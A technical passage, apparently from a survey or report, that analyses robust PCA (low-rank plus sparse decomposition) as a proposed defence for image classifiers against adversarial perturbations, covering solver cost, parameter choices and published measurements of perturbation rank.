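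Retraining a classifier on sparse parts means splitting the whole training set. By the same estimate, splitting the 1.28 million photographs in the standard ImageNet training set would take about a week on that workstation at 20 passes per channel, and nearly seven months at 600. PCP is deterministic, so each image needs to be split only once and the results can be stored.

Two common training methods undo this saving. One is to crop or rotate the images at random, since the sparse part of a crop is generally not the same as a crop of the sparse part. The other is adversarial training, because each step of PGD changes the image and therefore calls for a new split. (Computing the gradient through the solver is a separate problem, which "Attacks that take the decomposition into account" covers.)

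Randomised defences have a similar burden. In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) delete random pixels from an image, fill the gaps by fitting a low-rank matrix, and give the classifier the result. They make ten versions of every training image, so the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 require 500,000 reconstructions.

### Faster solvers and what they give up

General-purpose interior-point solvers need very few steps, but the cost of each step grows like n⁶. Lin and colleagues put their limit at about 100 rows on a personal computer of the time. They compared three more practical methods on random matrices. These are their results for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 100 with 100,000 corrupted entries:

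| Method | Decompositions | Seconds | Non-zero entries in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated proximal gradient | 132 | 130.4 | 109,632 |
| Alternating, repeating steps 1 and 2 until they settle before each step 3 | 49 | 77.3 | 104,298 |
| Alternating, with steps 1 and 2 once per pass | 25 | 23.0 | 99,999 |

Accelerated proximal gradient solves a relaxed problem in which L and S need not add up to M exactly, and it left nearly 10,000 spurious non-zero entries in S. These hardly matter when only L is needed, but a sparse-only classifier would receive them as part of its input. The fastest method's drawback is theoretical. Lin and colleagues proved that it converges, but they proved a convergence rate only for the slower alternating version.

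*Informed Non-convex Robust Principal Component Analysis with Features* (Xue, Deng and colleagues, 2017) describes two non-convex solvers that avoid the nuclear norm. AltProj alternates between subtracting L from the data and keeping the largest remaining entries as S, and subtracting S and finding a low-rank matrix close to what is left. Fast RPCA writes L as the product of two thin matrices with r columns each and adjusts them by gradient descent. For a given accuracy, its running time grows like rn², while the time for each full decomposition in PCP grows like n³.

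Both methods have their own exact recovery guarantees, but because they are not convex, they can't guarantee the best available answer for every input. Their recovery guarantees also allow a smaller share of corrupted entries as the rank rises. In simulations with 200 by 200 matrices, Xue and colleagues found that none of the earlier non-convex methods recovered a wider range of matrices than the convex ones. Their own method did better, but it needs extra information about the row and column patterns of L, which a single photograph doesn't provide.

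Choosing the rank r is a further difficulty for a defence. A photograph has no true rank, so whoever sets r directly decides how much of the picture goes into L and is lost to the classifier.

Stopping early is a more drastic shortcut. In *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, Teo and Nguyen (2024) run two to six passes inside a transformer network and replace the singular value step with one that takes less compute, so the recovery theorem no longer applies to the result.

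### Forming the matrix

PCP operates on a matrix, and there are several ways to make one from an image. The choice affects which images have low rank, and therefore what the classifier receives.

Consider a black 224 by 224 image with white diagonal lines, each one pixel thick and 32 pixels from the next. The table shows what happens to the lines when λ is one over the square root of the matrix's longer side:

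| How the matrix is formed | Size | Rank | Objective with lines in L | Objective with lines in S | Lines go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 224 × 224 | 32 | 224 | 104.8 | S |
| Three identical channels side by side | 224 × 672 | 32 | 388 | 181.5 | S |
| Patches of 8 by 8 pixels, one per column | 64 × 784 | 1 | 39.6 | 56 | L |
| 100 copies of the image, one per column | 50,176 × 100 | 1 | 396 | 700 | L |

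In a single channel, horizontal and vertical structures tend to have low rank, but diagonal lines don't, because their white pixels are in a different place in each row. *The Augmented Lagrange Multipliers Method for Matrix Completion from Corrupted Samplings* (Meng, Yang and Zhou, 2014) used a method of this kind to remove noise from single greyscale images by keeping the low-rank part. The method worked best on regular textures and repeated structures.

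Yang and colleagues measured how many singular values are needed to capture 90% of an image's energy, which usually means the sum of the squared singular values. Fewer than five were enough for the vast majority of CIFAR-10 images, and about 10 out of 64 for the slightly larger images in Tiny-ImageNet. However, these images are only approximately low-rank. An approximation with 90% of the energy can still differ from the image by 32% of its l2 norm, and the missing part may include edges that a classifier needs.

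The simplest way to handle a colour image is to run PCP separately on each of its three channels. The three splits are then independent, so an edge may go to S in the red channel and to L in the green one, which changes its colour in the classifier's input. *Tensor Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2017) notes that a single channel may not have low rank. Its experiments replaced 10% of the pixels in colour images with random values and took the low-rank part as the restored image. Splitting each channel separately restored the images less well than splitting all three together as one three-dimensional array.

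Yang and colleagues instead join the channels side by side, because the channels have closely related structures. Low rank then means that all three channels share a few column patterns. The first two rows of the table suggest that this doesn't change the split for a grey image, since both objective values rise by the same factor, √3, but it does matter for strong colours. For example, a pure red 20 by 20 square on a black 224 by 224 image has 400 pixels. If PCP treats the red channel alone, the threshold is 224 pixels and the square goes to L. If the channels are side by side, the threshold is 672 pixels and the square goes to S. A white square of the same size goes to L both ways.

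With patches, low rank means that a few small patterns recur anywhere in the picture. All the patches containing part of the diagonal lines are identical, so the lines have rank 1 and end up in L. A classifier that uses only the sparse part would have detected the lines with the one-channel matrix, but with patches they are missing from its input.

In a stack of whole images, as in the surveillance video, low rank means that the images resemble one another pixel by pixel. Unrelated photographs of dogs and lorries don't. Stacking is also awkward for classification, because the sparse part of a new image depends on the other images in the stack, and each new image requires splitting the entire stack again.

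### Choosing λ

Raising λ penalises non-zero pixels in S more heavily, so content moves into L, and lowering it does the reverse. More precisely, raising λ never increases the l1 norm of the optimal S or reduces the nuclear norm of the optimal L, although this doesn't determine how each pixel changes.

For a uniform rectangle on a black background, the switch happens at 1/λ² pixels. On a 224 by 224 image, these are the largest squares that stay in S:

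| λ | Switch at | Largest square that stays in S |
|---|---|---|
| Half the standard value | 896 pixels | 29 by 29 |
| Standard value, 1/√224 | 224 pixels | 14 by 14 |
| Twice the standard value | 56 pixels | 7 by 7 |

When the classifier receives only S, a lower λ therefore keeps larger objects in its input, but it can also let through more of the perturbation. If λ is low enough, S is the whole attacked image and the defence does nothing. A higher λ removes more of both the objects and the perturbation. These effects are reversed for a classifier that receives L.

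Candès and colleagues got slightly more appealing results on one of their videos with about twice the standard value of λ, and *Tensor Robust Principal Component Analysis with A New Tensor Nuclear Norm* also notes that careful tuning can improve on the theoretical choice. In both cases the criterion was how well the two parts separate, so the best λ for a classifier under attack may be different.

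Rescaling an image's brightness doesn't change the proportions of the split between the low-rank and sparse parts, but subtracting the average brightness can. Many classifiers subtract it from their inputs, so it matters whether the subtraction happens before or after PCP.

### Preparing S for a classifier

S is negative wherever the image is darker than L, but image files and many image-processing programs expect values from 0 to 1. There are several ways to convert it, shown here for an S whose values run from −0.2 to 0.3:

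| Conversion | −0.2 becomes | 0 becomes | 0.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Take absolute values | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Replace negative values with 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Halve and add 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Stretch to fill the range from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Candès and colleagues show the absolute values of S in their pictures, which is fine for display but makes a dark mark look the same as a bright one. Replacing negative values with zero removes dark marks completely. Halving S and adding 0.5 keeps the signs as long as S stays between −1 and 1, which PCP doesn't guarantee. It also halves the contrast, and saving the result as an 8-bit image rounds away some of the faintest detail.

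Stretching each image separately is riskier. In the example it doubles every difference, including any part of the perturbation that survives in S. The stretch also depends on just two pixels, the darkest and the brightest in S. If an attacker raises the maximum from 0.3 to 0.8, the zeros that make up most of S become 0.2 instead of 0.4, which changes the whole background of the classifier's input.

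A neural network can accept negative numbers, so the simplest option is to leave S as it is and retrain the classifier on sparse parts. The input averages and scales are recomputed from these sparse parts and then held fixed.

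## Why the low-rank part is discarded, and what that assumes

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no paper that proposes or tests sparse-only input as a defence against adversarial images. Discarding L and giving the classifier S is therefore best treated as a proposal. Related methods have been published, and several of the proposal's assumptions can be tested by arithmetic alone.

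The most closely related work uses S for recognition without an attacker. Luan, Fang and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting sparse error of robust PCA for face recognition*, identified faces under changing light, occlusion and disguise. They report that S holds more information about identity than the low-rank part does. They summarised S by its sparsity and smoothness rather than giving it to a classifier as an image. Luan and Li (2014), in *Facial Feature Extraction Based on Robust PCA and Histogram*, make the same claim about S for partly corrupted and occluded faces. *Micro-Expression Recognition Using Robust Principal Component Analysis and Local Spatiotemporal Directional Features* uses S to pick out brief, faint facial movements. These results bear on which part contains useful information, not on robustness under attack, because a disguise isn't optimised against the recogniser's gradients.

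### The case for discarding L

Attacks with an l-infinity budget usually change nearly every pixel slightly. Putting such a change in S would add a lot to the objective, because every non-zero pixel in S adds to it. If a few row and column patterns can describe all the changes, L can absorb them while adding little to the objective. Edges, lettering and small objects are strong, cover few pixels and rarely repeat from row to row, so they should end up in S. Discarding L would then remove the perturbation together with the smooth background and leave the outlines for the classifier.

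There is some evidence that perturbations are spread out. *Feature Purification* (2020) reports that, when perturbations were rebuilt from the features of an adversarially trained network, those against an ordinary network were "dense", meaning that they needed more of these features than those against a robust network. This result concerns learned features, not pixels, and does not establish the rank of the perturbation.

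Candès and colleagues suggest that, in a table of documents and the words they use, L could capture the words common to all the documents, and S the few key words that distinguish each document from the others. An image classifier likewise needs whatever distinguishes one image from another, so perhaps it needs S.

The weak point is the assumption that a spread-out perturbation has low rank. A perturbation can change every pixel and still have no repeated pattern. *TensorShield*, which keeps the low-rank part, assumes that perturbations have high rank, because attacks mostly add high-frequency detail that people don't notice. High frequency doesn't guarantee high rank either, so neither density nor frequency determines which part a perturbation enters. For example, a checkerboard that alternates between +e and −e has the highest spatial frequency an image can hold, but its rank is 1, because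 every row is either the first row or its negative.

For sparse-only input to work, all of the following have to hold:

- The harmful part of the perturbation enters L.
- Enough of the information that identifies the class enters S.
- The split is stable, so that a small change to the image doesn't cause a large change in S.
- The classifier has learned from sparse parts and not from ordinary photographs.
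- The attacker doesn't adapt to the decomposition.

The defender controls only the training, which also makes the other assumptions harder to satisfy. Once a classifier receives only S, only perturbations that change S matter. It therefore isn't enough to show that perturbations computed for an ordinary classifier end up in L, because an attacker who knows about the decomposition will look for perturbations that don't ("Attacks that take the decomposition into account").

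### Sparsifying front ends

The closest theoretical support comes from defences that make an image sparse in a different way. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes an image of N pixels as a weighted sum of N wavelets, which are small patterns of light and dark at different positions and scales. Before the image reaches the classifier, the defence keeps the K largest weights, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the image.

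Only the component of the perturbation along the K retained wavelets gets through. Marzi and colleagues modelled the weights of a linear classifier as random. They proved that if the attacker knows the classifier but ignores the front end, the front end reduces the attacker's shift in the score to about K/N of its original size. An attacker who knows both can target the retained wavelets, but the remaining fraction is still at most of order K/N times a power of log N, as long as each wavelet is confined to a small area.

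Both results require that the perturbation doesn't change which K weights are largest. A sufficient condition is

smallest retained weight > 2ε · (largest l1 norm of any wavelet)

Marzi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. A perturbation of about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut its accuracy from 98.2% to zero. After they kept 2% of the wavelet weights and retrained the classifier, its accuracy was 97.3% against an attacker who ignored the front end and 94.6% against one who knew about it.

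The results for neural networks are less impressive once the attacks get stronger. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, used an attack based on a linear approximation of a four-layer network for all ten digits. The front end raised accuracy from 8.9% to 84.0%, with the attacker aware of it. The same group's *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) added PGD with 100 random restarts and tried three budgets:

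| Defence on MNIST | Clean accuracy | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsifying front end | 99.0% | 92.2% | 61.0% | 13.2% |
| Adversarial training | 99.2 to 99.5% | 95.8% | 93.0% | 90.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the front end alone raised robust accuracy from 11.3% to 39.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.1% to 62.3%. Adding a milder front end to adversarial training improved robust accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* acknowledges that sparse projections alone are not enough against large perturbations.

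Even the favourable results don't carry over to PCP, because "sparse" means something different there. The wavelet front end approximates the entire image. It keeps a smoothly shaded wall because the wall needs few wavelets, whereas PCP can put the wall in L, which is discarded when only the sparse part is used as input.

The theory also depends on K being small, and the best values in these experiments were usually 1–5% of N. To apply the formula to S, we would have to treat each pixel as a pattern. S can easily be non-zero at two-thirds of the pixels, as the count below shows, so the formula would guarantee removing only about a third of the attack. The condition on the smallest weight would also require every non-zero pixel of S to differ from zero by more than 2ε, which is 16 brightness levels at the usual budget of 8/255, but PCP allows S to have many non-zero pixels closer to zero than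 that.

### The sparse PCA results

Steunou and colleagues provide the most recent evidence from a paper with "sparse" in its title. They computed 100 to 200 features from each image with either PCA or sparse PCA, and trained a small neural network on the features. They did this on MNIST, where each sparse component used about 5% of the pixels, and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, where the task was to distinguish aeroplanes from frogs.

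Sparse PCA did better throughout. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA and fell below 80% with PCA. At a budget of 0.2, it was around 70% with sparse PCA and close to random guessing with PCA. The gap was wider under PGD with 40 steps, but only slight under a black-box attack that tries random changes to square regions. The comparison is between two kinds of PCA, so it doesn't show how either compares with a network that receives the whole image.

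Steunou and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the case where a linear classifier with weights u follows the projection W. If there are two classes, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer when

margin > ε · (l1 norm of Wᵀu)

where the margin is the distance of the clean score from the decision threshold. They argue that sparsity shrinks the right side. For a single component, that's correct. Its weights have total length one, so if they spread evenly over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, an attacker can shift the component by 28ε. If they spread evenly over 39 pixels, the shift is at most about 6.2ε.

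However, the advantage can vanish when a classifier combines many components. With 200 components of 39 pixels each, an average pixel appears in about ten of them, and its contributions add up. If the components cover the image evenly and u is random, the total is about as large as for ordinary PCA. The guarantee is sound, but the measured advantage probably needs a further explanation, such as pixels that no component uses.

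Sparse PCA does not split the image as PCP does, and it also responds differently to a perturbation. It multiplies every image by the same W, fixed after training, which is a linear operation. PCP solves a new optimisation problem for each image, and its answer can change abruptly. Sparse PCA also keeps the main directions of variation and discards the rest, so it is closer in spirit to a defence that keeps the low-rank part.

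### Where a perturbation goes on its own

To test whether perturbations enter L, we can begin with the simplest case, a perturbation on an otherwise black image of 224 by 224 pixels. Let e be the size of the change to each affected pixel. With the standard λ of 1/√224, or about 0.067, the objective values are:

| Perturbation | All in L | All in S | PCP's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel raised by e | 224e | 3,353e | L |
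| Checkerboard of +e and −e | 224e | 3,353e | L |
| 8 by 8 tile of any +e and −e, repeated across the image | at most 634e | 3,353e | L |
| Random choice of +e or −e at each pixel | about 2,850e | 3,353e | Split between them |
| Uniform square, 14 by 14 | 14e | 13.1e | S |
| Uniform square, 15 by 15 | 15e | 15.03e | L |
| One pixel | e | 0.067e | S |

The uniform offset is the best case for the defence, because putting it in L adds about 15 times less to the PCP objective than putting it in S. For a single pixel, S adds about 15 times less than L. A uniform square goes into S if it is narrower than about 15 pixels and into L if it is wider, as in the earlier bright-square example. Brightness doesn't affect this threshold, so PCP has no built-in tendency to treat faint changes as noise.

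Random signs are the most relevant case here, because FGSM also moves every pixel by exactly +e or −e. Putting the whole perturbation in L gives an objective only 15% lower than putting it all in S, and the matrix Y from the earlier test shows that neither is optimal. If everything were in S, every entry of Y would have to be λ in size, and a random matrix of this kind has a spectral norm of about 2, twice the limit. If everything were in L, Y would have to be UVᵀ. For a full-rank image, the root mean square of its entries is exactly 1/√n, which is λ, so some entries must exceed λ unless they all have the same size, which is extremely unlikely for a random pattern. PCP therefore splits the perturbation between L and S, and a classifier that receives only S still gets part of it.

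How much of a real attack goes to L or S depends on how orderly its signs are. Signs that repeat in tiles go to L, even if the tile is irregular, while unrelated signs go partly to S. A gradient from a trained network could fall anywhere between these cases, and only measurement can show where (see "What measurements show about perturbations and image content").

### When the perturbation is added to an image

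These costs can mislead once there is an image underneath, because PCP splits the sum of the image and the perturbation, not the perturbation alone. The earlier four-pixel image with rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), which PCP splits into a flat grey square and a bright corner, is small enough to show the effect. Here is what happens to S when an attacker changes some of the pixels by 0.1:

| Change to the image | Rows of S afterwards |
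|---|---|
| None | (3, 0), (0, 0) |
| All four pixels raised | (3, 0), (0, 0) |
| Top-left pixel raised | (3.1, 0), (0, 0) |
| Bottom-right pixel raised | (3, 0), (0, 0.1) |
| Bottom-right pixel lowered | (2.89, 0), (0, 0) |

The uniform offset vanishes from the classifier's input, as the proposal predicts. But when either the top-left or the bottom-right pixel is raised, the whole change reaches the classifier.

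On its own, a one-pixel change belongs in S, but when the attacker lowers the bottom-right pixel to 1.9, L absorbs the change. To keep rank 1 with 1.9 in that corner and 2s beside it, L needs 2 × 2 / 1.9, or about 2.11, in the top-left corner. S must make up the difference between that value and 5. As a result, S changes at the top-left pixel, which the attacker left alone, by slightly more than the attacker changed the bottom-right one.

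The growth can be much greater. For example, the image with rows (7, 2) and (2, 1) has a low-rank part with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and its sparse part is again a 3 in the top-left corner. If an attacker lowers the bottom-right pixel from 1 to 0.9, the top-left entry of L rises from 4 to 4.44 and the 3 in S falls to 2.56, so a change of 0.1 in one pixel changes both entries by 0.44.

This undermines the assumption that the split is stable, even when no solutions are tied. The effect may be weaker in larger images, which have many more pixels to constrain L. But PCP does not guarantee that S changes less than the image does, and a defence that sometimes enlarges perturbations needs testing on photographs before anyone relies on it.

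### How many pixels S must contain

For most images, S is not mostly zeros, even though it is called the "sparse part". Counting degrees of freedom shows that it has room for a perturbation that covers the whole image.

By the earlier count, an L of rank r and an S with m non-zero pixels in chosen positions can together reach a set of images with at most r(2n − r) + m dimensions. The space of all n by n images has n² dimensions, one for each pixel. If the first number is smaller than the second, the reachable images have no volume within that space, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. There are only finitely many ways to choose the m pixels, so trying all of them doesn't help. Since L + S must equal the image exactly, almost every image needs

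m ≥ n² − r(2n − r) = (n − r)²

For a 224 by 224 image, the minimum is:

| Rank of L | Non-zero pixels in S, at least | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45,796 | 91% |
| 20 | 41,616 | 83% |
| 40 | 33,856 | 67% |
| 112 | 12,544 | 25% |
| 154 | 4,900 | 10% |

For S to be zero at 90% of the pixels, L would need a rank of about 154 out of a possible 224, which is not low. This count of non-zero pixels is a minimum, so the S that PCP returns may have more.

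The exceptions to "almost every" include the white squares in the earlier examples, whose pixels match exactly, and may include cartoons and screenshots. In a photograph, sensor noise usually destroys exact matches. Strictly, the argument applies to images whose brightness can take any value, but 8-bit rounding doesn't restore the lost patterns. Many of the non-zero pixels may be very faint. A defender could set these to zero, but L and S would then no longer add up to the image, and the defence would need its own analysis, as Stable PCP does.

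The count explains how dense noise can stay in S. If a perturbation changes only pixels where S is already non-zero, and doesn't push any of them to zero or past it, then adding it to S leaves the signs of S unchanged. With L also unchanged, the same matrix Y still proves that the split is optimal. Unless another split is equally good, PCP therefore keeps L as it was and puts the entire perturbation in S, which is passed to the classifier.

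With an L of rank 40, such a perturbation can use at least 33,856 pixels. It can always move each pixel's value in S away from zero by the full budget, and can move it towards zero by the same amount unless it reaches zero first. The earlier linear classifier gives a rough idea of the damage. On an undefended image of this size, an attacker could shift its score by about 79. If the classifier's weights are unrelated to the signs of S, about half of the 33,856 pixels can move by the full budget in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by about 27. If the values in S are large enough for the other half to do so too, the shift is about 53. In these estimates, PCP removes between a third and two-thirds of the attack's effect, far less than the wavelet front end removes by keeping 2% of its weights.

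By contrast, a perturbation that only strengthens or weakens the layers already in L, without reversing any, leaves S unchanged. If L has rank 40, an attacker can adjust 40 such layers. L can also absorb other perturbations, but it has only 16,320 degrees of freedom in total, while an attacker can set 50,176 pixels independently. The assumption that the perturbation enters L therefore requires it to fit the limited range of patterns L can hold, not just to be smooth or dense.

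### One perturbation shared by many images

Discarding the low-rank part seems most justified when an attacker adds the same perturbation to many images and the defender decomposes them together as one matrix. Suppose the matrix has 100 columns, each a whole 224 by 224 image. The perturbation adds the same 50,176 numbers to every column, so its contribution to the matrix has rank 1, whatever it looks like. This is true even of random signs, which PCP divides between the low-rank and sparse parts when it decomposes a single image.

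The standard λ for this matrix is 1/√50,176, which is 1/224. If the perturbation changes every pixel by e in either direction, it adds 2,240e to the objective when placed in L and 22,400e when placed in S. In general, the amount added is smaller in L by a factor equal to the square root of the number of attacked images. The perturbation, considered alone, therefore goes to L even if the attacker alters only two images in the stack.

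This advantage depends on the images sharing a perturbation, but PGD normally computes a separate one for each image. With 100 unrelated patterns of random signs, putting them in either L or S adds about 22,400e to the objective, so PCP gains almost nothing by choosing L. If the attacker alters only one image, either choice adds exactly 224e. A defender also can't know in advance whether the images in a stack carry the same perturbation.

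Even when L absorbs the shared perturbation completely, it also absorbs whatever else the images have in common, so discarding L removes both. If c is the content that all the images share and d is the perturbation, every column contains c + d. No decomposition can separate c from d using these columns alone, because any other pair with the same sum would give the same matrix.

The harm from discarding the low-rank part depends on the task. *Micro-Expression Recognition Using Robust Principal Component Analysis* splits video clips of faces into low-rank and sparse parts, with each frame as one column of the matrix. The person's identity accounts for most of the information and goes into the low-rank part, while the sparse part keeps the slight movements. Discarding the low-rank part suits this task because the label depends on the movements, but a classifier that had to identify the person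 would lose most of the information it needs.

Candès and colleagues give a similar example with photographs of one face under different lighting. The face forms L, while S contains the shadows and bright reflections. If an attacker added one perturbation to all of these photographs, discarding L could remove it, but the classifier would have to recognise the person from the shadows and reflections. Unrelated photographs have less in common, so L would take less of each object. S would still lack the average image and any other patterns that PCP assigned to L, so the classifier would have to learn without them.

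## What measurements show about perturbations and image content

Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. If that holds within a single image, it supports sparse-only input, because PCP would be more likely to put the perturbation in L, the low-rank part, which the defence discards. They used PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. On ImageNet, they attacked three ordinary networks (a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet and a Vision Transformer) and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50. They also attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CUB-200, a bird photograph dataset.

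### Changes in the image's singular values

Liu and colleagues computed the singular values of the colour channels before and after the attack for 1,000 randomly chosen images in each setting, and plotted the relative changes. About 70% of the changes were close to zero on ImageNet and about 80% on CUB-200. The changes clustered even more tightly around zero for the adversarially trained network. Liu and colleagues infer that a perturbation acts mainly along a few dominant directions.

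In *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) had earlier made a similar plot for 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found that PGD mostly affects the smaller singular values and concluded that the perturbations are approximately low-rank.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these plots, because they show the singular values of the image, not those of the perturbation. No singular value can change by more than the spectral norm of the perturbation, a standard bound that *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) applies to attacked images. A perturbation can therefore make a large relative change to small singular values but not to large ones.

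A 224 by 224 image with an average brightness of 0.5 has a largest singular value of at least 112. Moving every pixel up or down by 8/255 at random adds a full-rank perturbation with a spectral norm of about 0.94. This changes the largest singular value by less than 1%, but it could nearly triple a singular value of 0.5. A plot of relative changes would therefore show the effect concentrated in the small singular values, even though the perturbation is pure noise. Only a comparison with random noise of the same size could show how much of this pattern comes from an attack.

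Three quantities are easy to confuse here: the rank of the perturbation, the change in the image's singular values, and the amount of the perturbation that PCP puts in L. The four-pixel image with rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), whose singular values are 6 and 1, is enough to separate them:

| Change to the image | Rank of the change | New singular values | PCP puts the change in |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four pixels raised by 1 | 1 | 7.85, 1.15 | L |
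| Bottom-right pixel raised by 1 | 1 | 6.24, 1.76 | S |
| Bright corner moved to the opposite corner | 2 | 6, 1 | S |

The first two changes have rank 1, but PCP puts one in L and the other in S. The second raises the smaller singular value by 76% and the larger by 4%. The third change has full rank and leaves the singular values unchanged.

### The rank of the perturbation itself

In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues rebuilt Carlini–Wagner perturbations for 1,000 images from only the top 20% of the perturbations' singular values. The median l2 norm was 2.27 for the original perturbations and 2.44 for the rebuilt ones. Discarding singular values can only reduce the norm, so they must have enlarged the rebuilt perturbations afterwards, presumably until the attacks worked again.

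We can use this to roughly estimate how much of the perturbation's energy the top layers hold. The energy is the sum of the squared pixel changes, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. If the classifier is nearly linear around the image and the top layers hold a share q of the energy, the rebuilt perturbation must be 1/√q times as long as the original to have the same effect. The increase in length from 2.27 to 2.44 corresponds to a q of about 87%.

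In a large matrix of random numbers, the top 20% of the singular values hold only about 54% of the energy, and the norm would have had to rise to about 3.1. These perturbations are therefore more orderly than noise. But 20% is not a very low rank. For a 224 by 224 image, it means a rank of about 45, and a matrix of that rank has 36% as many degrees of freedom as the image has pixels.

Cho, Ko and Kang (2026), in *SRAP*, measured the energy directly. They use PGD to protect portraits from face-swapping software, by confusing the network that extracts a person's identity from a picture. The table gives their results for ten face images of 512 by 512 pixels, next to the shares expected for a large random matrix:

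| Layers kept, out of 512 | Share of energy, PGD perturbation | Share of energy, random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 58.5% | 14% |
| 50 | 83.2% | 31% |
| 100 | 94.2% | 53% |

Measurements on ten faces with an identity network are good evidence that PGD perturbations can be approximately low-rank within one image, but they are a narrow basis for conclusions about classifiers of ordinary photographs.

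The shares also indicate roughly how PCP would split such a perturbation on a black image. If every pixel changes by e, putting the perturbation entirely in S adds about 11,590e to the objective. Putting it entirely in L adds at most about 6,830e, compared with about 9,830e for random signs. PCP should therefore favour L more strongly than it does for random signs, but the image's own content can still change the split.

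Savostianova and colleagues asked a different question, which is whether a low-rank perturbation is enough to fool a classifier. Their attack, LoRa-PGD, makes the perturbation of each channel by multiplying two thin matrices with r columns or rows, so its rank can't exceed r. (Clipping the attacked image to valid brightness values can raise the rank of the actual change.) They allowed an l2 norm of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet, and ran ten steps. The table shows the percentage of images whose predicted class stayed the same, for attacks that started from an FGSM perturbation where the l2 norm was equal:

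| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of full rank, same l2 norm | 7.0% | 88.3% | 1.4% | 44.0% |
| 20% of full rank, same l2 norm | 3.1% | 86.7% | 0.7% | 43.2% |
| 50% of full rank, same l2 norm | 1.0% | 85.7% | 0.3% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary PGD | 1.8% | 85.0% | 0.3% | 39.9% |
| 10% of full rank, same nuclear norm as PGD | 0.2% | 71.8% | 0.1% | 23.7% |

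On CIFAR-10, 10% of full rank is about three layers. Perturbations of this rank changed 93% of the ordinary network's predictions, compared with 98% for ordinary PGD. Against the adversarially trained network, they changed 11.7% of predictions, compared with 15% for ordinary PGD. The comparison in the last row of the table is less even, because a perturbation with few layers can have a much larger l2 norm for the same nuclear norm.

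In a side experiment, Savostianova and colleagues ran ordinary PGD to the end, kept only the top r singular components of the perturbation, and got essentially the same robust accuracy as with their low-rank attack, LoRa-PGD. Much of the harm that PGD does to an undefended network therefore seems to come from the strongest components of the perturbation. The success of LoRa-PGD alone doesn't show this, because strong low-rank attacks could exist even if ordinary PGD didn't produce them.

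### How a low-rank perturbation can sit in high-rank components

*TensorShield* keeps the low-rank part of the image, based on what seems to be the opposite claim, that gradient-based attacks appear in the high-rank components. It supports this by showing that classifiers recover some of their accuracy when given a low-rank approximation of the attacked image. It does not measure the rank of the perturbation.

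Both claims can be true, because "high-rank components" here means the later, weaker layers of the attacked image, and a perturbation with few layers can still be weaker than the photograph's main layers. Changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 7. If its strongest layer holds 6.9% of the energy, as in the portraits, that layer has a singular value of about 1.8, while the photograph's strongest layer has one above 100. An approximation that keeps only the strongest layers of the attacked image could therefore drop most of the perturbation, even if the perturbation has low rank.

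Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) provide further evidence in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* that attacks take effect in the later layers. They treated the rows of a single image as the data for PCA and rebuilt the image from more and more components. For each image, they recorded the number of components at which the network's final answer became its top prediction, and the network's confidence in that answer at that point.

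They did this for three ImageNet networks and three attacks, with 100 attacked images for each combination. A simple classifier given only these two numbers told attacked images from clean ones with an average detection rate of 93.36% across networks and attacks. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar, 2020), a later paper from the same group, summarises the hypothesis behind this result, which is that an attacked image needs significantly more components than a natural one before the network reaches its final prediction.

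This evidence doesn't apply to L, the low-rank part from PCP. Truncating an SVD removes layers because they are weak, whereas PCP can put even a faint pattern in L if it covers the whole image. A perturbation that TensorShield would remove by dropping weak layers could therefore survive in L, which would benefit a defence that keeps only the sparse part.

### Low rank across many images

"Low rank" can also describe a collection of perturbations. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, computed a perturbation for each of many images, flattened each perturbation into a row, scaled it to length one, and stacked the rows in a matrix. On CIFAR-10, the singular values of this matrix fell quickly, whether the perturbations came from FGSM, the plain gradient or DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest decision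 boundary. The pattern was similar for 500 and 10,000 images.

Perturbations for different images point partly in the same directions. Kamath and colleagues used the strongest shared direction as a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes the network misclassify many images. Perturbations from 64 images were enough to find this direction, and using 128 or 1,024 worked no better.

They also proved a guarantee. Let κ be the average squared overlap between the individual perturbations, each scaled to length one, and the best shared direction. Suppose also that any change reaching far enough along an image's own perturbation fools the network on that image. For any positive δ below √κ, a perturbation along the shared direction, in one of its two signs and 1/δ times as long as the longest individual one, then has

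fooling rate ≥ (fooling rate of the original attack) − (1 − κ)/(1 − δ²)

For example, with κ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the universal perturbation is twice as long as the longest original and loses at most 13 percentage points.

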